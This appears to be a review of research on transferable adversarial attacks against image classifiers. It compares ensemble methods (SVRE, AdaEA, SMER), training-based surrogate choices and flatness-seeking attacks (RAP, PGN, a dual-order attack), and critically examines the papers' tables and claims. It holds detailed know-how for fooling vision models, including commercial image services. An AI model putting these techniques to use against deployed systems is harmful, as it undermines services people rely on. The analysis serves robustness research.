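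Other factors varied with the mix of architectures. Ensembles of equal size differed in their members' accuracy, and BiT models are usually pre-trained on more data than an ordinary ResNet. Zou and colleagues did not report gradient similarity or flatness for the different mixes, so we cannot use their results to decide between the three accounts of why ensembles transfer.

The study also attacked six hybrid networks, which combine convolution and attention and are the closest it comes to a target family that no surrogate represents. NAMEA with the stronger base attack fooled them 74.8% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the transformers and 83.7% for the CNNs. But the study tested only the ensemble with two members from each family on the hybrids, so it is unclear whether mixing families helped more than using a single family would have.

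### Ensembles made only of transformers

A strong enough attack can often fool CNNs even if the ensemble contains none. In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) used ViT-B/16, PiT-B, DeiT-B and Visformer-S as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. A basic iterative attack that weighted the surrogates equally had an average success rate of 36.1% on four ordinarily trained CNNs and 58.6% on four ordinarily trained transformers outside the ensemble.

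The method makes randomised variants of each surrogate by dropping attention heads, rescaling attention scores and mixing features in other layers. It tunes the amount of randomness so that examples built on one surrogate's variants transfer to the other three. It also gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss and takes steps three times as large. With the same base attack, the method raised average success on the four CNNs to 86.9%. When the attack also randomly resized the image at each step, success reached 98.4% on the CNNs and 99.9% on the transformers, which almost closed the gap between the families.

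Part of the original gap arose because the attack was not fully optimized against its own surrogates. With equal weighting, the examples fooled two of the four surrogates less than 80% of the time. Cao and colleagues report that larger steps alone raised average success on CNNs, including adversarially trained ones, from 48.1% to 65.5% across four base attacks. Low transfer to another family may therefore result from a weak search as well as a poor choice of surrogates.

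These results show that an ensemble does not need a CNN to transfer well to CNNs, at least with a large budget. The study has no CNN-only or mixed ensemble for comparison, so it does not establish that transformers are the best choice. Its success rates are also not directly comparable with NAMEA's 26.6% for a transformer-only ensemble, which had smaller surrogates and half the budget. Visformer-S contains convolutions, so the ensemble was not entirely free of CNN-like design.

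Cao and colleagues list MobileViTv2, a hybrid network with a less familiar design, among their target models. But in all 20 rows of results, its reported success rate equals the average for the seven CNNs beside it, to one decimal place. The column almost certainly contains that average under the wrong label, so it gives no evidence about transfer to hybrids.

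## Experiments on gradient agreement and model smoothness

If dissimilar gradients make an ensemble transfer better, an attack should presumably preserve the differences between its surrogates. Two well-known attacks are instead designed to reduce them. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced SVRE to lower the variance of gradients across surrogates. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdaEA, which ignores pixels where the surrogates disagree. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argued that suppressing the differences is a mistake, and reported higher success rates for SMER, which uses the surrogates one at a time.

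### How SVRE and AdaEA handle disagreement

At each step, SVRE computes the average gradient ḡ over all surrogates at the current image x. It then runs an inner loop on a trial copy x̃, which starts at x. Every inner step picks a surrogate k at random and uses the gradient

g = ∇L_k(x̃) − ∇L_k(x) + ḡ(x)

The first two terms together are the change in that surrogate's gradient since the loop began. Suppose two surrogates have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) at x, so ḡ is (0.5, 0.5). On the first inner step, the first two terms cancel, and SVRE moves along (0.5, 0.5) whichever surrogate it picks. When the loop ends, SVRE discards the trial copy and uses the accumulated inner gradients to move the real image.

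Xiong and colleagues adapted this correction from a training method, where it removes the noise caused by picking training examples at random. Plain averaging has no such noise, because it uses every surrogate at every step. The correction therefore cannot explain why SVRE does better than plain averaging. A more likely reason is the inner loop, which collects gradients from images further along the path.

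The first of AdaEA's two parts sets the surrogates' weights. For each surrogate, the attack takes a trial step along that surrogate's gradient and measures the resulting loss on each of the others, relative to the loss that the other surrogate's own gradient could produce. It averages these ratios for each surrogate, multiplies the averages by 10, and applies a softmax to get the weights. If one surrogate's average ratio is 0.1 higher than another's, it gets 2.7 times the weight. Because the other surrogates stand in for the unseen target model, a surrogate gets little weight if they do not share its weaknesses, even if the target model does.

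The second part of AdaEA is the filter. At each pixel, a surrogate's gradient is a vector of three numbers, one for each colour channel. The filter averages the cosines between the surrogates' vectors and leaves the pixel unchanged in that step if the average is −0.3 or less. With four surrogates the average cannot fall below −0.33, so the filter acts only where the four directions nearly cancel. If the directions were random, it would act on about 3% of pixels. If the three channels always rose and fell together, it would act on every pixel where the surrogates split two against two, or three in eight. Plain averaging moves even these pixels by a full step, because the attack uses only the sign of the average gradient.

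Chen, Yin and colleagues report that AdaEA's average success rate on CIFAR-10 was more than 15 points above SVRE's, which was about 3 points above that of plain averaging. They used two small CNNs and two small transformers as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### What SMER does differently

SMER also runs an inner loop on a trial copy, but without SVRE's correction. It follows the gradient of one surrogate at a time, in random order. In the example above, its first step would be along (1, 0) or (0, 1), not (0.5, 0.5). It also adjusts a weight for each surrogate to raise the ensemble loss, which Tang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning.

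In the momentum version of the attack, the surrogates are less independent than this suggests. SMER rescales each inner gradient to a standard length and adds it to a running sum, and the trial copy moves along the sign of that sum. With four surrogates, the sum contains one gradient from each after four inner steps and four from each after 16. Its sign then sets the direction of the real step, together with momentum from earlier steps. So SMER also averages the surrogates' gradients, but it collects them at different points along a path. The rescaling also removes most of the effect of the weights, because a larger weight no longer gives a surrogate more influence on the sum. It only changes how the surrogate's softmax divides probability among the labels.

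SVRE, AdaEA and SMER change only how they combine gradients from a given set of surrogates, whereas the account based on dissimilar gradients is about which surrogates to choose. Choosing surrogates and combining their gradients seem largely separate problems, since in Zou and colleagues' tests, swapping in Swin-T helped all three attacks by similar amounts against the other transformers.

SMER may even steer towards agreement between surrogates, because its inner loop updates the image with one surrogate at a time, as the common weakness attack does. Tang and colleagues' measurements do not test this, because their discrepancy measures how far an attack departs from plain averaging, not how far the surrogates disagree. They define it as the reciprocal of the cosine between the attack's direction and the surrogates' average gradient at the same image. After an early dip, discrepancy rose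 most for SMER, but it also rose throughout for SVRE and AdaEA, which were meant to reduce it.

### Do earlier methods fail on mixed ensembles?

Tang and colleagues say that earlier attacks become much less effective when the ensemble mixes CNNs and transformers, or when the target model comes from a family outside the ensemble. They re-ran those attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows average success rates for a mixed ensemble of ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T against five CNNs and six transformers. TI-DIM is a momentum attack that also uses shifted and resized copies of the image.

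| Base attack | Target models | Plain averaging | SVRE | AdaEA | SMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | CNNs | 61.7% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Basic iterative | Transformers | 55.8% | 49.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| Momentum | CNNs | 81.8% | 85.4% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| Momentum | Transformers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| TI-DIM | CNNs | 73.0% | 82.0% | 75.4% | 95.3% |
| TI-DIM | Transformers | 45.7% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 84.6% |

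SMER did best in every row, but its lead over AdaEA ranged from 0.2 to 29 points. On transformers, SVRE did worse than plain averaging with the two simpler base attacks but better with TI-DIM. AdaEA beat plain averaging throughout, which suggests that reducing disagreement is not harmful in mixed ensembles.

A second test compared AdaEA and SMER on different kinds of ensemble, using the momentum attack and three target models from each family:

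| Four surrogates | AdaEA on CNNs | AdaEA on transformers | SMER on CNNs | SMER on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All CNNs | 78.9% | 42.9% | 91.4% | 51.6% |
| All transformers | 61.9% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Two of each | 74.2% | 71.6% | 85.8% | 83.4% |

With a CNN-only ensemble, AdaEA's success rate is 36 points lower on transformers than on CNNs, and SMER's is 40 points lower. Replacing two of the CNNs with transformers lowers AdaEA's success rate on CNNs by 5 points and SMER's by 6. So with this base attack, SMER declines as steeply as AdaEA, which the SMER paper criticises. The results with TI-DIM support the claim better. In the mixed ensemble, SVRE's success rate is 26 points lower on transformers than on CNNs, while SMER's is 11 points lower.

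Changing the surrogates raised success on transformers more than changing the attack method. Moving from four CNNs to the mixed ensemble raised it by 29 points for AdaEA and 32 for SMER, while moving from AdaEA to SMER with the same surrogates raised it by 9 to 12 points. Much of the gain from new surrogates again seems to come from covering the target's architecture family. In a three-member ensemble attacked with SMER, replacing ResNet-18 with Swin-T raised success on Swin-B from 52.0% to 91.3%, but on ViT-B only from 75.3% to 79.0%. The same replacement lowered average success on CNNs from 81.9% to 71.3%.

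The ablations don't establish why SMER works. Visiting the surrogates in random order was about 5 points better than using a fixed order. Adding adjustable weights to plain averaging raised the success rate, and adding the inner loop raised it again. But the study didn't test the inner loop with fixed weights, so it doesn't show whether the full attack needs adjustable ones. The gain from adjustable weights in plain averaging may not carry over, because the weights control each surrogate's influence there but not in the finished momentum attack.

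Extra computation could also explain SMER's advantage. Each method took ten outer steps, so with four surrogates plain averaging used 40 gradients, while SMER's inner loops used 160. Tang and colleagues observe that SMER's lead over AdaEA tends to grow with the size of the ensemble, and suggest that greater diversity is the reason. But the number of inner steps also grows, from 12 with three surrogates to 16 with four. Sixteen inner steps of 1.6 colour levels each can move the trial copy across the whole budget of 16, so SMER samples gradients from a wide region around the image. That could improve transfer even if the differences between surrogates were irrelevant.

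### Training models to disagree

*TRS*, a paper on defense, trained ensembles with a penalty on the absolute cosine between members' gradients. It then tested them with white-box attacks, in which the attacker can inspect the whole ensemble. The results below are for MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an epsilon of 0.1. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the ensemble still classifies correctly.

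| What the training penalised | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, and gradient length at the training images | 91.2% | 73.4% |
| Similarity, and the greatest gradient length near each image | 95.6% | 93.0% |

The last row is the full TRS method. It searches around each training image for the point where the members' gradients are largest and penalises their size there. This makes the models smoother over a region, not just at single points.

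The gap between the two attacks in the first row fits the theory that dissimilar gradients offer little protection without smoothness. The penalty controls the gradients at the training images. The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the clean image, but the 50-step attack follows the gradients as they change, and in a model that isn't smooth their direction can soon become quite different.

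However, white-box results are only indirect evidence about transfer. An attack on the combined ensemble can succeed without examples transferring from one member to another. Small gradients also make each member harder to fool, so the rise from 0.0% to 93.0% may not come from reduced transfer. *TRS* reports that both penalties were important when tested separately, and that smoothness contributed slightly more.

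The researchers also tested transfer between members directly, by building adversarial examples on one and trying them on another. Transfer was low only for TRS and DVERGE, an earlier defence that trains members on adversarial examples. It was high for GAL, another defence that penalises gradient cosines but does not enforce smoothness. This is better evidence that low cosines alone do not stop transfer. An attacker who picks surrogates for their low cosines on clean images may therefore end up with models that share most of their weaknesses.

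A third test used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models as surrogates and the defended ensemble as the target. The attacker had 18 attempts at each image, and the attack counted as successful if any of them worked. At an epsilon of 0.4 on MNIST, TRS kept more than 85% robust accuracy, while DVERGE kept 20.2%. So smooth models with dissimilar gradients are difficult targets, but none of the experiments used them as an attacker's surrogates.

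### Slightly robust surrogates

Zhang and colleagues studied the smoothness of the surrogate model. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, in many ways, and used each network alone as the surrogate for attacking four other CNNs. Keeping the surrogate's architecture fixed isolates the effect of training, which is rarely possible in experiments that swap architectures.

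Strengthening the surrogate's adversarial training, meaning using larger perturbations in the training images, first increased transfer and then reduced it. Examples built on ImageNette surrogates showed the same pattern against commercial image services. At a budget of 8/255, untargeted examples fooled Baidu's service 30.0% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 38.2% with a surrogate given weak adversarial training and 22.2% with one given strong adversarial training.

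Zhang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Weak adversarial training made the surrogate much smoother while keeping its gradients fairly similar to the target models'. Stronger training added little smoothness and further reduced the similarity. They suggest that adversarial examples shift the training data away from the natural images that the target models learned from, which makes the gradients less similar.

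They tested the idea with other changes to the training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels, Cutout hides part of an image, and label smoothing lowers the correct label's probability below 1. They also tried regularisers, which penalise large gradients or sharp minima without changing the data. The table shows untargeted success averaged over the four target models at a budget of 8/255. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the weakest and strongest settings.

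| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 27% |
| Cutout | 80%, 65% | 26%, 23% |
| Mixup | 60%, 34% | 17%, 10% |
| CutMix | 48%, 19% | 14%, 8% |
| Label smoothing | 50%, 53% | 11%, 9% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient over pixels | 95% | 68% |
| Penalty on the logits' gradients over pixels | 94% | 70% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient over weights | 91% | 31% |
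| Sharpness-aware minimisation over weights | 97% | 52% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation and logit-gradient penalty | 98% | 77% |

No augmentation improved average transfer at this budget, and the three that alter labels reduced it most. Every regulariser helped. Sharpness-aware minimisation was the best single method on CIFAR-10, but the pixel-gradient penalties did better on ImageNette, even though their advantage in smoothness was smaller there than on CIFAR-10.

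The gradient measurements help separate the effects of gradient similarity and smoothness. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was 0.141. Penalising the surrogate's loss gradient over pixels left the cosine almost unchanged at 0.139 but raised success on VGG-16 from 71% to 93%, a gain that is hard to explain by similarity. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised the cosine to 0.196 and success to 94%, with a much smaller gain in smoothness. Label smoothing made the surrogate smoother but cut the cosine to 0.047, and success fell below 50%.

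The label-smoothing result may be weaker evidence about smoothness than it seems. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the loss's curvature, without dividing by gradient length, and attribute label smoothing's effect to shorter gradients. As in the halved-loss example, scaling down the loss lowers its curvature without changing any adversarial example.

Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, success correlated less with similarity and more with smoothness as the budget grew. With ResNet-50 as the target model, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while for smoothness it rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This would be expected if smoothness determines how far from the clean image a gradient remains useful. Together the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the dataset, target model and budget. The surrogate's accuracy on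 clean images had little relation to transfer.

In one comparison, the surrogate whose gradients were more similar to the target's transferred worse. The target was a VGG-16 trained with Mixup. Its gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with those of a ResNet-18 trained with Mixup, and only 0.038 with those of an ordinary ResNet-18. Yet adversarial examples from the ordinary surrogate fooled the target 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the Mixup surrogate. Matching the training method did help against adversarially trained models. Examples from the ordinary surrogate fooled a strongly adversarially trained VGG-16 22% of the time, compared with 70% for a surrogate trained the same way as the target.

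### From single surrogates to ensembles

Most of these results concern one surrogate at a time, and they measure similarity between the surrogate and the target model. They show what makes a good ensemble member, but not whether the members should differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues also tested some ensembles built with LGV, which collects versions of one network during further training. In these tests, adding members helped only if they were good surrogates themselves. At a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, a single network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had an average success rate of 76%. The rate was 70% for an ensemble collected from that network by ordinary further training, and 81% for one collected with continued sharpness-aware minimisation.

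This favours choosing well-trained surrogates before considering how much they disagree. Differences in training can still provide coverage, as the results on adversarially trained targets suggest. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes LEA2, an attack by Qian and colleagues that combines ordinary, weakly robust and robust surrogates in one ensemble.

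*Defense That Attacks* (2025) later supported the rising part of the adversarial training curve, though not necessarily the fall at higher strengths.

Training may also explain some of the differences between architecture families. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B/16 as surrogates against six CNNs. Adversarial examples made on the usual version, which was pre-trained on a large collection and fine-tuned with Mixup and other augmentation, fooled the CNNs 39% of the time on average. Those made on a version trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimisation fooled them 61% of the time, although that version was less accurate on clean images (80.2% compared with 84.5%). The two versions differed in pre-training, augmentation and training objective, so the gain may not come from smoothness alone. But they had the same architecture, and the 22-point difference is as large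 as many that experiments on mixed ensembles attribute to architecture.

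## Experiments on flatness, and on flatness when the ensemble changes

An attacker can also keep the same surrogates and change where the search ends. Of the three accounts, only the flatness account predicts that this will help much. Chen and colleagues tested this on ensembles of four and six surrogates, so their results also show how much flatness depends on the surrogates the attacker has.

### The first attacks to search for flat ground

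*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) introduced RAP. With L as the loss on the true label, which the attacker wants to raise, RAP solves

maximise over x′ the value of: min over ‖e‖∞ ≤ ξ of L(x′ + e)

This is close to the min-max objective of the common weakness attack, but it uses the loss at the worst nearby point and not the change in loss. PGN, the attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalises the length of the gradient at a nearby point xᵢ instead:

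maximise over x′ the value of: L(x′) − λ‖∇L(xᵢ)‖

The RAP researchers built untargeted examples on ResNet-50 using four standard attacks, with and without RAP, and plotted the loss around them. The examples built with RAP were in flatter regions. The PGN researchers claim to be the first to verify empirically that examples at flat optima transfer better. Their attack took 30 seconds per batch of images, while RAP took 207. RAP runs 400 outer steps with eight inner steps each.

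*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* concludes from the success of the two attacks that flatness and transfer are positively correlated. That is a reasonable guess, but both attacks also compute more gradients than their baselines, and at more points. A loss plot shows that the search reached a flatter region of the surrogate's loss, but not that flatness caused the transfer. A more direct test would compare many examples with the same loss on the surrogates but different flatness.

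### Flatness and closeness with six surrogates

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten attack steps. Their main ensemble had six surrogates: four ordinary ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and XCiT-S12, a small adversarially trained transformer. They tested the examples on 31 target models. Sixteen were ordinary classifiers, eight were adversarially trained, and seven had other defences, such as compressing the image or removing noise before classifying it.

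They added each of the two components of the common weakness attack separately to a momentum attack. The flatness component first moves the image by about one colour level in the direction that weakens the attack, then takes the attack step using the gradient at that point. The closeness component is the search that uses one surrogate at a time.

On ViT-B/16, the closeness component raised success by nearly 30 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this gain to the model's resemblance to one of the surrogates. The combined attack reached about 90%.

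They also ran the components without momentum. The table gives averages of those results for 12 ordinary CNNs (all except AlexNet), three ordinary models that use attention (ViT-B/16, Swin-S and MaxViT-T), and the eight adversarially trained models.

| Six surrogates, no momentum | Plain iterative attack | With flatness | With closeness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNNs | 77.4% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 87.6% |
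| Ordinary attention models | 44.3% | 65.5% | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| Adversarially trained models | 29.8% | 36.5% | 73.6% | 76.5% |

Flatness helped on all three groups, but its effect may partly overlap with that of momentum. Momentum alone raised success on the attention models from 44.3% to 63.8%, almost as much as the flatness component did.

Closeness had its largest effect on the adversarially trained models. The combined attack did worse than closeness alone on both groups of ordinary models, so the effects of the two components were not additive.

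### The same attacks with four ordinary ResNets

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues removed the two adversarially trained surrogates and kept the four ordinary ResNets. These runs used momentum, so their absolute levels are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

| Four ordinary ResNets, with momentum | Momentum alone | With flatness | With closeness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
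| Ordinary CNNs | 85.9% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary attention models | 58.3% | 67.7% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| Adversarially trained models | 34.8% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.7% |

The flatness component still helped on every group, and it helped most on the attention models, the ordinary classifiers least like the surrogates. The closeness component raised success on ordinary CNNs by 9 points but lowered it on the attention models by 3. On ViT-B/16, the momentum attack succeeded 52.9% of the time. Flatness raised this to 61.9%, closeness lowered it to 48.8%, and the combined attack had the lowest rate, 46.6%, about half its rate with six surrogates.

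The contrast is even greater for XCiT-L12, a large adversarially trained transformer. The combined attack fooled it 18.2% of the time with four surrogates and about 70% with six, including its smaller relative XCiT-S12. Adding the same two surrogates raised the ordinary momentum attack's success only from 16.3% to 19.8%, so the attacker needed both a related surrogate and a search that made use of it.

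With four surrogates, all the components had almost the same success rate on XCiT-L12, between 18.2% and 18.5%. Some of these successes may be the model's ordinary errors, because even the weakest attack in the comparison had a rate of 14.9%. The two-point gain from flatness on this model is therefore weaker evidence than the nine-point gain on ViT-B/16.

A second CNN-only ensemble, made up of Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152, gave a similar result for flatness. On the three attention models, the average was 56.6% for momentum alone, 64.9% with flatness, 59.2% with closeness and 57.9% with both. So closeness does not always hurt when the surrogates and target come from different families, but it helped only slightly here.

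Zou and colleagues' Swin-T test fits this pattern, since the common weakness attack did better against Swin-B but worse against the other transformers. Looking for a point close to every surrogate's optimum seems to make the adversarial example more specific to models like those surrogates.

### What changed along with the architectures

The comparison of four surrogates with six does not isolate the effect of architecture, because adding the two models introduced both a transformer and adversarial training and also enlarged the ensemble.

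Ensemble size alone is an unlikely explanation. With the plain iterative attack, going from four surrogates to six lowered average success on the attention models from 59.0% to 44.3%, and also lowered it on the other two groups. With momentum, the same increase raised success on the attention models from 58.3% to 63.8%. Neither change comes near the effect of adding the closeness component.

Adversarial training is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the six-surrogate test without momentum, closeness raised success on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 43.4% to 88.5%, and on a similarly defended Inception-ResNet-v2 from 28.5% to 82.1%. The ensemble had no Inception networks, but its new surrogates were adversarially trained, as these targets were. The gain on ViT-B/16 might also come from robust surrogates being useful in general, rather than from XCiT-S12 being a transformer.

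Results with a smaller perturbation budget support the same conclusion. At 4/255, with all six surrogates and momentum, average success on the three attention models was 24.5% for the baseline, 29.4% with flatness, 26.1% with closeness and 23.9% with both. If XCiT-S12 gave the attack good coverage of ordinary transformers, closeness should have added more than 1.6 points. Closeness still helped on XCiT-L12, which resembles XCiT-S12 in design and training. The success rate there was 23.3% with closeness and 14.6% with flatness.

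Two more ensembles would separate these effects. One would add an ordinary transformer to the four ResNets, and the other would add only the adversarially trained ResNet-50. If closeness helped against ViT-B/16 only in the first ensemble, a shared architecture family would be the better explanation.

### Is it closeness or equal weight?

When the closeness component works, the reason may be that it rescales the surrogates' gradients to the same length, rather than that it brings their optima closer together. Rescaling prevents any one surrogate from dominating, as one can in the momentum attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of other attacks to the rest of the ensemble outweighing the only surrogate related to the target model. Rescaling could solve that problem without bringing the optima any closer.

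They saw the same problem in object detection, where they designed printed patches to confuse detectors. A patch made by averaging the losses of the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 looked much like one made for YOLOv5 alone. Across eight detectors, the patch for YOLOv5 alone left an average precision of 36.1%, and the averaged patch left 31.5%. The common weakness patch reduced it to 9.9%. (Lower precision means a stronger attack, and the eight detectors include the two surrogates.)

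The comparison doesn't include an attack that only rescales each surrogate's gradient and averages the results, which would show how much of the gain comes from weighting the surrogates equally. In the six-surrogate test, the average cosine between a surrogate's gradient and a target model's gradient was 0.024 on examples from the momentum attack and 0.032 on those from the combined attack. The average cosine between the target models' own gradients rose from 0.061 to 0.076. These increases agree with the theory, but they seem small compared with the doubling of success on adversarially trained models.

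The size of the inner steps is another reason for doubt. The argument that visiting surrogates in turn aligns their gradients uses a Taylor expansion that assumes very small steps. The stated step has a Euclidean length of 50 for images with colour values from 0 to 1. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 33 colour levels, twice the perturbation budget. The attack then clips the image back to within the budget. The expansion is therefore weak evidence about how this search behaves, although Chen and colleagues found that larger steps raised success up to a point.

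To check flatness and closeness more directly, they took adversarial examples and continued the attack on each of a set of adversarially trained target models to find that model's nearby optimum. They then plotted the loss along the line from the example to the optimum. The curves were flatter and the optima closer for the combined attack than for the momentum attack. This is better evidence than a plot on the surrogates because it measures the loss on the models the example has to fool. But it covers only one direction per model and compares the combined attack only with the momentum baseline, so it doesn't show how much each of the two components contributed.

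### Other routes from CNNs to transformers

With the four ResNets as surrogates, several attacks that do not explicitly seek flatness did better on ViT-B/16 than the flatness component.

| Attack on four ordinary ResNets | Gradients per surrogate | Success on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 52.9% |
| Momentum with flatness | 20 | 61.9% |
| Momentum with random resizing and padding | 10 | 64.3% |
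| VMI, which corrects the gradient using nearby points | 200 | 81.7% |
| SSA, which alters the image's frequencies | 200 | 81.4% |
| SSA with the common weakness attack | 210 | 71.7% |
| RAP | 3,400 | 50.2% |

With VMI or SSA, a CNN-only ensemble can fool this transformer about four times in five, but both attacks use many more gradients, which may explain their lead over the flatness component. Random resizing had no such advantage, since it used half as many gradients as the flatness component. Adding the common weakness attack to SSA lowered its success rate by 10 points, which again suggests that closeness hurts transfer when the ensemble contains no model related to the target.

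RAP explicitly searches for flat regions of the loss, which takes a lot of computation, yet it did slightly worse than momentum alone. That result is hard to explain if flatness improves transfer. RAP did better with the second CNN-only ensemble, where it raised success on ViT-B/16 from 51.6% to 56.8%.

The attacks test for flatness over different distances. The flatness component tests a point about one colour level away, while in RAP the reverse perturbation can reach 12 or 16 levels, which can be the whole budget. Two attacks that are both said to find flat regions may therefore be searching for quite different properties.

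How to measure flatness for several surrogates is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues report better results from applying their flatness component to the whole ensemble than to each surrogate separately, even though opposing slopes could cancel. Zheng and colleagues' attack, DRAP, which they derived from their theory, instead computes a reverse perturbation for each surrogate. It also selects surrogates along two dimensions of diversity.

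### Deceptive flatness

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, from November 2025, argues that searches for flat ground can stop in the wrong place. It distinguishes two measures. With L as a loss that the attacker wants to lower, and considering all points z within a distance ξ of the adversarial example x′, they are

Ψ₀(x′) = max over z of [L(z) − L(x′)]

Ψ₁(x′) = ξ · max over z of ‖∇L(z)‖

RAP seeks a low Ψ₀, meaning the loss changes little, and PGN seeks a low Ψ₁, meaning the gradient stays small. According to the paper, a search like RAP can settle in a poor region if its radius is too small. A search like PGN can get stuck in a small flat region surrounded by steep ones, which the researchers call deceptive flatness. An example in such a region is overfitted to the surrogate.

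The remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the two measures, βΨ₀ + (1 − β)Ψ₁, along with the loss. The researchers set β to 0.5.

The definitions do not quite support the diagnosis. If the gradient is small everywhere within the radius, the loss cannot change much there, so Ψ₀ never exceeds Ψ₁ for the same Euclidean radius. The paper's own proof includes this step. A low Ψ₁ therefore rules out steep regions within the radius. A real attack can still miss steep regions, but only because it samples a few points instead of finding the maximum, or because those regions lie outside the radius. The theorem also gives no reason to mix the measures, because its upper bound on the loss near the example, L(x′) plus the weighted sum, is tightest with Ψ₀ alone.

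### What the dual-order attack computes

In practice, the attack approximates both measures with gradients at four neighbouring points. It starts from a noisy copy of the image, where the gradient of the true label's loss is g₀. It takes g₁ after a small step that weakens the attack, g₂ at a point chosen from the difference between g₁ and g₀, and g₃ after another weakening step from there. The first version of the attack followed g₀ plus a small correction for flatness. The researchers found that its direction could reverse in later steps, so they added the other three gradients:

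g = g₀ + λ[β(g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β)(g₃ − g₂)] + g₁ + g₂ + g₃

With λ at about 0.003 and β at 0.5, the four gradients have weights of 0.998, 1.002, 0.998 and 1.002, so the attack adds them almost equally. The bracket, which is meant to represent the two kinds of flatness, hardly affects the direction. The attack may still favour flat regions of the loss, because it uses gradients from points where it does worse, as the flatness component of Chen and colleagues does. But its success is little evidence for the dual-order formula. The paper's charts show the best results at intermediate values of β, which is hard to explain if the bracket has so little weight.

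The ablation helps to locate the gain. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the success rates were:

| Version of the attack | ResNet-50 | Defended Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | PiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, averaged over 20 noisy copies | 79.9% | 62.1% | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| With the gradients at neighbouring points | 87.2% | 70.5% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| With more varied sampling as well | 90.1% | 71.1% | 55.4% | 58.7% |

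In the main comparison, RAP fooled ViT-B/16 23.7% of the time from the same surrogate, and PGN 50.7%. Averaging gradients over noisy copies, without a flatness term, did almost twice as well as RAP and came within 5 points of PGN. This averaging may also find flat regions of the loss, because an image with a high average loss over a wide neighbourhood is likely to lie in one. The noise here reaches 48 colour levels, three times the budget.

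The extra gradients then added 7 to 13 points, but they raised the time per image batch from 0.62 to 2.34 seconds. A fair control would use the same time for more noisy copies. That might not add as many points, since the full attack's results levelled off beyond about 13 copies.

The researchers' direct evidence of flatness is a set of plots showing the surrogate's loss for a few images along two random directions. Their attack's examples sit on visibly broader plateaus than those of the six attacks they compared it with. But each image has over 268,000 colour values, so a random direction will usually miss the few directions in which the loss curves most. The plots also do not show the loss of any target model.

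### Flatness across architecture families

Of the seven attacks, the dual-order attack transferred best between CNNs and transformers, in both directions. The averages below are for one surrogate at a time. The CNN surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and the CNN targets were Inception-v3, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. GI-MI is a momentum attack with no flatness term.

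| Surrogate and target model | GI-MI | RAP | PGN | Dual-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNs against ViT-B/16 | 19.5% | 24.9% | 51.0% | 55.8% |
| ViT-B/16 against CNNs | 75.0% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| Swin-T against CNNs | 61.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% | 92.0% |

The better searches gained most where the surrogate was a poor match for the target. Switching from GI-MI to the dual-order attack raised success by 36 points when CNNs attacked ViT-B/16 and by 13 points when ViT-B/16 attacked CNNs, although the second case had less room for improvement. This fits the results from the four ResNets, where flatness also helped most on the attention models. But even the best search left a 32-point difference in success between the two directions. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not address the difference in what CNNs and transformers attend to, and they hope to close that gap in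 future work.

The gain also varied with the surrogate. Against ViT-B/16, the dual-order attack beat PGN by 8.1 points with Inception-v4 as the surrogate but by only 1.0 with ResNet-50. A small advantage for one flatness method over another may therefore disappear when the surrogate changes.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* also tests ensembles, averaging the logits of each of the six possible pairs of its four CNN surrogates. The dual-order attack had the highest success rates for every pair, against two ordinary and three adversarially trained CNNs. This extends the single-surrogate results to small ensembles. But because all the surrogates and targets were CNNs, the tests cannot show whether a flatter search would compensate for a missing architecture family, or whether it would still help if the ensemble included that family.

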